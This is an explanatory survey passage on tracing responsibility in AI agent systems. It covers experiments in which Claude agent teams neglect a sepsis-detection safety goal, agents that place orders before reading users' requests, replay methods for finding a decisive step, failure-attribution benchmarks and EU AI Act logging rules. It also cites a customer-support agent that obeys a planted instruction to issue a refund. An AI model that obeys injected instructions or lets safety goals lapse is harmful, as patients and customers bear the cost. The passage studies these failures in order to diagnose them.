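Other philosophers reject the link between how much an agent caused and how much blame it deserves. Sartorio, in *Causation Doesn’t Come in Degrees*, questions whether one person can be more of a cause than another. Matthew Talbert argues that solving causal puzzles is irrelevant to whether someone deserves blame, because outcomes and their causal links to our actions do not make us blameworthy. Chockler and Halpern accept that their definitions leave out an agent's intentions and alternatives, both of which seem necessary for moral judgement. An investigator can use the formulas to work out how an outcome depended on each agent, which is one input to a judgement about blame.

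### Why a team can be less safe than one agent

The methods described so far divide responsibility for one past event. Developers also want to know why teams of AI agents behave worse than a single agent built on the same model. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the reason is diffusion of responsibility, psychologists' term for people's tendency to leave a problem to others when many could deal with it.

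In the main experiment, agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95% of cases and a business goal of spending an average of at most $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both goals, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. Of the 100 patients in the test set, 28 had sepsis. Meeting the safety goal meant treating at least 27 of them at $4,000 each, which brought the average above $1,000.

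The researchers compared one agent with a team of nine, made up of a project manager and eight coders who each wrote one part of the program. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases that the finished program caught. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's score was about 59 percentage points below the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less for two other Claude models.

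Here the treatment is the way the work is organised, and the outcome is the safety score. The three mediators are whether any agent tested the whole program on real data, whether any noticed that it was missing sepsis cases, and whether any tried to fix it. A language model read the transcripts and labelled each run. The researchers then estimated how much each arrangement improved on the basic team, with and without these behaviours in the regression.

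| Arrangement | Gain in safety score over the basic team | Gain with the three behaviours held equal | Share accounted for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 0.241 | 0.039 | 84% |
| Team with group chat | 0.125 | 0.032 | 74% |
| Team with a safety lead | 0.264 | 0.064 | 76% |
| Team with a safety document | 0.152 | 0.144 | 6% |
| Team with both lead and document | 0.318 | 0.120 | 62% |

The three behaviours thus accounted for 84% of the gap between the single agent and the team. In a second experiment, on a program that recommended news articles, they accounted for only 16%, which was not statistically significant. This may be partly because teams noticed harm in only about 7% of those runs, compared with 27% in the sepsis task.

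Srinivasan and colleagues caution that only the total effects are causal. They assigned the arrangements at random but only observed the behaviours, so the 84% could reflect other differences between runs. With the other behaviours held equal, runs in which an agent noticed harm scored 0.176 lower. Noticing harm is unlikely to make a program worse. More plausibly, agents notice more harm when the program is bad, in which case part of the causation runs from the outcome to the mediator. The labelling model also had access to each run's final score, which could have influenced its labels even though it had to support them with quotations. The regression also gives each behaviour the same effect in every arrangement, so it cannot detect interactions between behaviours and arrangements.

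The evidence about the remedies is stronger, because the researchers assigned those at random too. In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote a document setting out the safety requirements for the whole program and named one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file. In the sepsis task, this brought the teams' scores back to the level of a single agent. Naming a lead without the document was the next most reliable. The document alone helped modestly and inconsistently. It hardly changed how often agents tested the program, so it apparently helped by making them more cautious in their own parts of the work.

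Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for the safety of the whole program did not reliably help either. Giving one agent both the duty and the power to act worked better than giving everyone the duty, but the experiment cannot show whether the duty or the power mattered more. All the models were versions of Claude.

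Responsibility in Chockler and Halpern's sense is not necessarily divided among the agents in such a team. If any one of nine agents could have repaired the program, each agent's failure to do so has a responsibility of 1, because a repair by that agent alone would have prevented the harm. This value stays at 1 as the team grows, though each agent may become less likely to act.

### One agent for each user

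*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) shows participation falling in this way under a different design. It studied agents that serve different users but share a resource, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar, and compared one coordinator serving every user with a team in which each user had a separate agent. The treatment is this separation, and the outcome is how well the group does as a whole.

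Teams did worse than the coordinator in all four settings. When researchers' agents shared a computing budget, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message each other achieved 30% of the best possible value, while the coordinator achieved 64%. As Claude Sonnet 5 teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of agents that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10%.

Adding a lead to direct the other agents improved results for teams of every size. Teams with a lead and an instruction to rank jobs by value beat the coordinator when there were four or eight users. These results are consistent with no agent having taken responsibility for setting priorities in teams without a lead, but they do not prove it, because adding a lead introduced new instructions as well as a new role.

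In the clinic setting, teams of Opus 5 agents booked urgent patients in time, and found new appointments for the patients they displaced, in 70.5% of cases, compared with 84.3% for the coordinator. More detailed instructions raised the teams' rate to 95.3%. The coordinator did not get those instructions, so they may have done more than undo the harm of dividing the work among agents. We therefore cannot use their effect to measure how much of the gap between the teams and the coordinator they explain.

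Paliskara and colleagues came closer to isolating one mediator in a setting where personal assistants arranged group orders and bookings. In each scenario, one user made a particular request, which almost always reached the agent that placed the order, but the agent often placed the order before reading it. Orders met the request 56–68% of the time when the agent had read it and 19–36% when it had not. Other differences between the orders could have contributed to this gap, so the researchers reran failed episodes with changed rules.

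| Rule in the rerun | Request honoured, Opus 5 | Request honoured, Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 45.5% | 30.3% |
| Only a lead can place the order | 47.4% | 29.4% |
| Nobody can place an order with messages unread | 73.1% | 62.3% |

Many failed episodes succeeded when rerun unchanged, so the first row is the right baseline for the others. Requiring agents to read their messages made a large difference, while appointing a lead made almost none. The reading requirement acts directly on the mediator, so its effect is better evidence than a regression would be that premature orders caused many of the failures. It doesn't show how much of the gap between teams and the coordinator is due to premature orders, because the researchers reran only failed episodes.

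## Finding the step that decided an agent's run

An AI agent works in steps, such as calling a model, retrieving a document or using a tool. When a run ends badly, the developer usually has a log of the steps and wants to know which one to fix. Here the treatment is what the agent did at one step, the mediators are the later steps, and the outcome is the result of the run.

An agent may decide on a harmful action at an earlier step than the one that carries it out. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) gives the example of a customer-support agent that receives a message with a planted instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. The tool call that issues the refund only carries out a decision the agent has already made.

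### Three ways to rerun a step

To measure a step's effect, Shah keeps everything before it, has the model choose that step again many times, and compares the new outcomes with the original one. The answer depends on what happens to the later steps. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, distinguishes three measures:

- **Fresh randomness:** the agent takes every later step again, with new random choices.
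- **Original randomness:** the agent takes every later step again, but reuses the random draws of the original run.
- **Pinned steps:** every later step stays exactly as it was in the original run.

Both kinds of rerun give a total effect, and holding the later steps fixed gives the pure direct effect. Mahale subtracts this direct effect from the total effect under the original randomness. The remainder is the total indirect effect, which Mahale calls the mediated effect.

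Statisticians call the reuse of random draws "common random numbers" and normally use it to reduce noise in simulations. In analyses of agent runs, it also changes which steps appear to matter.

### A four-step example

Mahale illustrates this with an invented chain of four steps, each of which takes the value 0 or 1. An idle step comes first, then a retrieval, then another idle step. These three values are random, with equal chances of 0 and 1, and the idle steps influence nothing. Finally, a tool call copies the retrieval's value with probability 0.9 and takes the opposite value otherwise. The result is

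outcome = 0.5 × retrieval + 0.5 × tool call

In the original run, the retrieval and the tool call are both 1, so the outcome is 1. The table shows the average change in the outcome when the agent chooses each step again.

| Step | Total effect, fresh randomness | Total effect, original randomness | Direct effect | Mediated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First idle step | −0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
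| Second idle step | −0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tool call | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0 |

When the reruns use fresh randomness, the first idle step scores the same as the retrieval. Rerunning from the idle step also reruns the retrieval, which comes out as 0 half the time, so the average outcome falls from 1 to 0.5. Mahale proves that the two scores are equal in every run of this chain, so more reruns cannot distinguish the two steps. If the reruns use the original randomness instead, the retrieval comes out as 1 again whatever the idle step does, so the idle step scores 0.

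Half the new choices leave the retrieval at 1. In the other half it becomes 0, the tool call copies it, and the outcome falls to 0, so the average change is −0.50. If we hold the tool call at 1, the outcome in those cases falls only to 0.5, and the average change is −0.25.

The direct effect relies on a state the agent would rarely reach. When the retrieval changes to 0, the tool call stays at 1 only one time in ten. Mahale therefore reports how likely the pinned steps would have been after the change.

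### When the decisive step scores zero

Reusing the original randomness can also hide the decisive step. In about one run in ten, the tool call takes the opposite value to the retrieval. Suppose the retrieval is 1 and the tool call is 0, so the outcome is 0.5. If the retrieval changes to 0, the same random draw makes the tool call 1, and the outcome is still 0.5. The retrieval's direct effect of −0.25 is cancelled by its effect through the tool call, so it scores zero, like an idle step. Its score with fresh randomness is also zero in these runs.

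The two routes cancel exactly only when they have equal weight. If the weights were 0.4 for the retrieval and 0.6 for the tool call, the retrieval's direct effect in such a run would be −0.2 and its total effect +0.1. A researcher would then see that the step matters but might misjudge how it affects the outcome.

A step can also score zero because the agent makes the same choice every time. If the tool call always copied the retrieval, rerunning it would change nothing, and all its effects would be zero even though it supplies half the outcome. Mahale therefore recommends checking how often a rerun changed the step. This matters for language models, which may make the same bad decision on almost every rerun. To test such a step, a researcher has to force a different action.

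### Why the mediated share can exceed one

Dividing the size of the mediated effect by the size of the total effect gives the share of a step's effect that passes through later steps, unless the direct and mediated effects oppose each other. For the retrieval in the table, the share is 0.25/0.50, or one half. In the system Y = 2X − 3M, the two effects do oppose each other, so the 300% that this calculation gives is not a true share.

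Mahale's example changes the outcome to

outcome = 0.2 × retrieval − 0.8 × tool call

With both steps at 1, the outcome is −0.6. Choosing the retrieval again has a total effect of +0.30 under the original randomness and a direct effect of −0.10. The mediated effect is therefore +0.40, and its "share" of the total is 0.40/0.30 = 4/3. Direct and mediated effects might oppose each other in practice if a retrieved document supports approving an application but also causes a later check to raise a flag.

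Ranking steps by this ratio would put the retrieval above a step that has a share of exactly 1 because it acts only through later steps. Statisticians had documented the problem by 1995. Mahale still committed in advance to ranking steps by the ratio, but noticed the flaw before collecting any data. Mahale then amended the plan to calculate a share only when the direct and total effects have the same sign and the direct effect is no larger than the total, and to report how many steps this rule excludes.

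### The point of commitment

Shah uses fresh randomness and recognises that it makes irrelevant early steps look important. Shah therefore proposes selecting the latest step whose effect is statistically distinguishable from zero. Shah calls this step the point of commitment because it is the last point at which a new choice could rescue the run.

Mahale applied this rule to 60 random runs of the four-step chain. The rule selected the tool call every time, but under the original randomness, the retrieval had the largest effect in 52 runs. The tool call had the largest effect in the other eight, probably because the retrieval's effects along its two routes cancelled.

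Shah's rule finds the step where the outcome became settled. The step with the largest effect is the one whose own choice made the most difference. A developer deciding where to put a final safety check could use Shah's rule, but one looking for the source of a bad value would want the step with the largest effect.

The disagreement arises because the tool call has a 10% chance of departing from the retrieval. If it always copied the retrieval, Shah's rule would select the retrieval too. The refund example is closer to this case, since issuing the refund follows almost automatically from the decision. Shah's rule also depends on the number of reruns. With ten reruns, the tool call has a 35% chance of coming out the same every time, in which case the researcher would see no effect.

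Mahale's paper is a single-author draft and tests the measures only on constructed chains. It proposes an experiment to test whether the features developers see in their logs, such as a step's duration or output length, identify the steps with the largest effects, but Mahale had no live system to run it on. Shah also validated the method on constructed chains and used simulated tools in the demonstrations. Neither paper shows how often the measures disagree in real agents.

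### Finding the faulty step from a log

In most research on real agent failures, a language model reads the log and judges which step went wrong. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the standard benchmark, Who&When, which contains 184 labelled failures from 127 systems of language-model agents.

They define a decisive error as a mistake whose correction would turn the failure into a success, with all earlier steps unchanged. The definition therefore uses the total effect of correcting a step. If a run has several decisive errors, they choose the earliest. Shah's rule instead selects the latest step that could rescue a run, so the two approaches may select steps at opposite ends of the same log.

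The definition also leaves unclear whether the agents would have succeeded by themselves after the correction, because it has the later actions "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". The three annotators judged this by reading the logs, not by rerunning the agents, and were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels.

The best method in 2025 found the right agent 53.5% of the time but the right step only 14.2% of the time, compared with about 11.6% for random guessing. Scores have since risen. *FALAT* (2026) searches backwards through the dependencies between steps. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models with simple prompts.

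| Method | Right step, shorter runs | Right step, longer runs |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 19% | 4% |
| GPT-4o, reading one step at a time (Zhang and colleagues) | 15–26% | 7–9% |
| *FALAT* | 46% | 29% |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 (Zheng and colleagues) | 43–52% | 25–39% |

The October 2026 scores on longer runs differ by multiples of 3.6 points, which implies that the test used only 28 runs. With so few runs, the differences between those models mean little, but all of them scored far higher than GPT-4o.

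Zheng and colleagues also trained probes on the internal activity of small open models. For Qwen 7B, a probe found the right step in 48% of the shorter runs, compared with 14% for the best prompt. They conclude that the models' internal activity contains information about the error that is missing from their answers. But the probes were trained on labelled examples, so some of their success could come from regularities in the labels, such as where in a run the errors tend to occur.

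Accuracy looks higher on benchmarks with planted errors than on natural failures. Duan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RecordRoute*, trained a simple model to rank steps by the words and word fragments they contain. It found the right step 90.9% of the time on Who&When Pro, which has planted errors, but only 27.1% of the time on TraceElephant, a set of natural failures. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found surface cues in Who&When Pro that can reveal the right step. The 90.9% may therefore partly reflect how the planted errors are worded, and the score on natural failures is a better guide to what a developer can expect.

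Some of the difficulty comes from the labels. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 29 of the Who&When failures and considered 14 of the labels uncertain. In nine of these, the agents made several attempts at the task, with different errors in each. In five, the fault was in the coordination between agents. For example, one agent told another to click a control that did not exist, and the second clicked an unrelated one. In seven, *DoVer* found no clear error at the labelled step. GPT-5's answer matched the label in 53% of the 15 clearer cases and 7% of the uncertain ones.

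### Testing a diagnosis by rerunning

Ma and colleagues therefore treat a diagnosis as a hypothesis and test it. Their system, DoVer, divides a failed run into separate attempts and has a language model suggest what went wrong in each. It then edits the plan or instruction at the suspected error and reruns the agents from there three times. If at least two reruns succeed, they count the diagnosis as validated. If the agents carry out the edit but make little or no progress, they count it as refuted.

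On the Who&When tasks, they validated about 16% of the diagnoses and refuted 14% to 21%. Most of the rest were inconclusive, often because the agents could not do what the edit required. In one case, the new instruction was to go straight to the bottom of a web page, but the browsing agent could scroll only one screen at a time. On an easier set of tasks, they validated 35% and refuted 24%.

A successful rerun shows that the edit was enough to make the run succeed, but not that the original step caused the failure. A clearer instruction may help the agents work around an error made elsewhere. Some runs might also have succeeded without any edit, as happened with many of the failed episodes that Paliskara and colleagues reran, so a developer should compare the edited reruns with unedited ones from the same point.

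*CausalFlow* (2026) has a language model propose several corrections for each step and reruns all later steps with each correction. A step counts as responsible if any of its corrections leads to success. Luck can therefore easily make a harmless step count as responsible. If an unedited rerun would succeed 20% of the time, five useless corrections would produce at least one success 67% of the time.

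Ma and colleagues also found that several edits could each repair the same run. Looking for the one responsible step may be a mistake, because the run had more than one point where a better choice would have repaired it.

### What a log must hold

The failure logs published with Who&When contain the agents' messages, but Ma and colleagues could not use them for reruns. They had to run the tasks again and save the full state of the system at every step.

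Mahale lists what a log needs before anyone can rerun a step and interpret the result. Even a rerun with fresh randomness requires:

- the order of the steps, and which earlier output each one used
- the exact input and output of every step
- the version of the model and of the software and hardware that ran it
- anything the agent read from outside, such as a web page as it stood at the time
- which tools are safe to run again, since repeating a tool call could issue a second refund
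- a fixed rule for scoring the outcome, without a language model as judge.

Researchers can reuse the original randomness only if the log also identifies the random draw behind each choice. Each draw should depend only on the run, the step and the repetition number. If the program takes random numbers from one continuing sequence, a changed step that uses one extra number will shift all the later draws. The researcher would then measure the effect with fresh randomness without realising it. Recording the draws this way takes no extra work if engineers plan for it when they design the system, but they cannot recover the information afterwards.

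Language models add another difficulty, because the same random draw can produce a different token when the earlier text changes. Suppose a model chooses between tokens A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. It draws a random number between 0 and 1, and picks A below 0.5, B from 0.5 to 0.8, and C above that. If an earlier change moves the probabilities to 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the boundaries move to 0.4 and 0.7, and the same number picks the same token as before only 80% of the time.

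Maximal coupling compares the two sets of probabilities and keeps the original token as often as possible given both, which is 90% of the time here. In Mahale's simulations, which used a somewhat larger change, it kept the token 82% of the time however many tokens there were. Reusing the number kept it up to 63% of the time with 32 tokens but as little as 0.4% with 100,000. Maximal coupling needs the original probabilities, so the log should include them, which Mahale considers the most demanding requirement. None of these simulations used a real language model.

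Finally, the same model must give the same output when nothing has changed. Mahale cites a test by Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, in which 1,000 answers to one prompt included 80 different versions, even with random sampling turned off. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They then differed because a server's calculations for one request vary slightly with how many others it handles at the same time. With software that removes this dependence, all the answers were identical. Shah obtained exact replays from a local model that handled one request at a time. For hosted models, a researcher can measure how often an unchanged rerun differs from the original actions, and should not report effects smaller than this variation.

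### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires some systems to keep logs and, in Article 86, gives some people a right to an explanation. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the right covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of most of the high-risk AI systems listed in Annex III, such as those that assess creditworthiness. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then explain the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision, but it does not have to identify which step inside the system produced the output.

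The European Commission's *Article 12* page states that high-risk systems must be able to record events automatically to help identify risks and major modifications, monitor the system after its release, and let the organisations that use it monitor its operation. The article sets minimum contents for these logs only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Even for those systems, it does not mention random draws or the state of the model at each step. A developer could therefore comply with Article 12 and still be unable to rerun a disputed decision.

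The duty to explain applies before the duty to keep logs. *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, a copy of Article 113, gives a general starting date of 2 August 2026, and none of the exceptions it lists covers Article 86. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the logging duty until 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III, and until 2 August 2028 for those that fall under the product safety laws in Annex I. Mahale points out that for about 16 months people can demand an explanation, but the Act does not yet require anyone to keep the records that might support one.

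The right may be weaker in that period than this suggests. The same regulation postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. It also provides that, for high-risk systems already on the market before the new date, the Act applies to operators only if the design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, this could exempt a bank that uses an existing credit-scoring system from explaining its decisions under Article 86.

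Once the logging duty applies, providers must keep only the logs under their control, for at least six months, according to activemind.legal's *Article 19* page. If an agent uses services from several companies, each company might hold logs for only part of the run. A European technical standard on logging could add more detailed requirements. According to Mahale, a draft was open for comment until 20 August 2026, but its text is not public.
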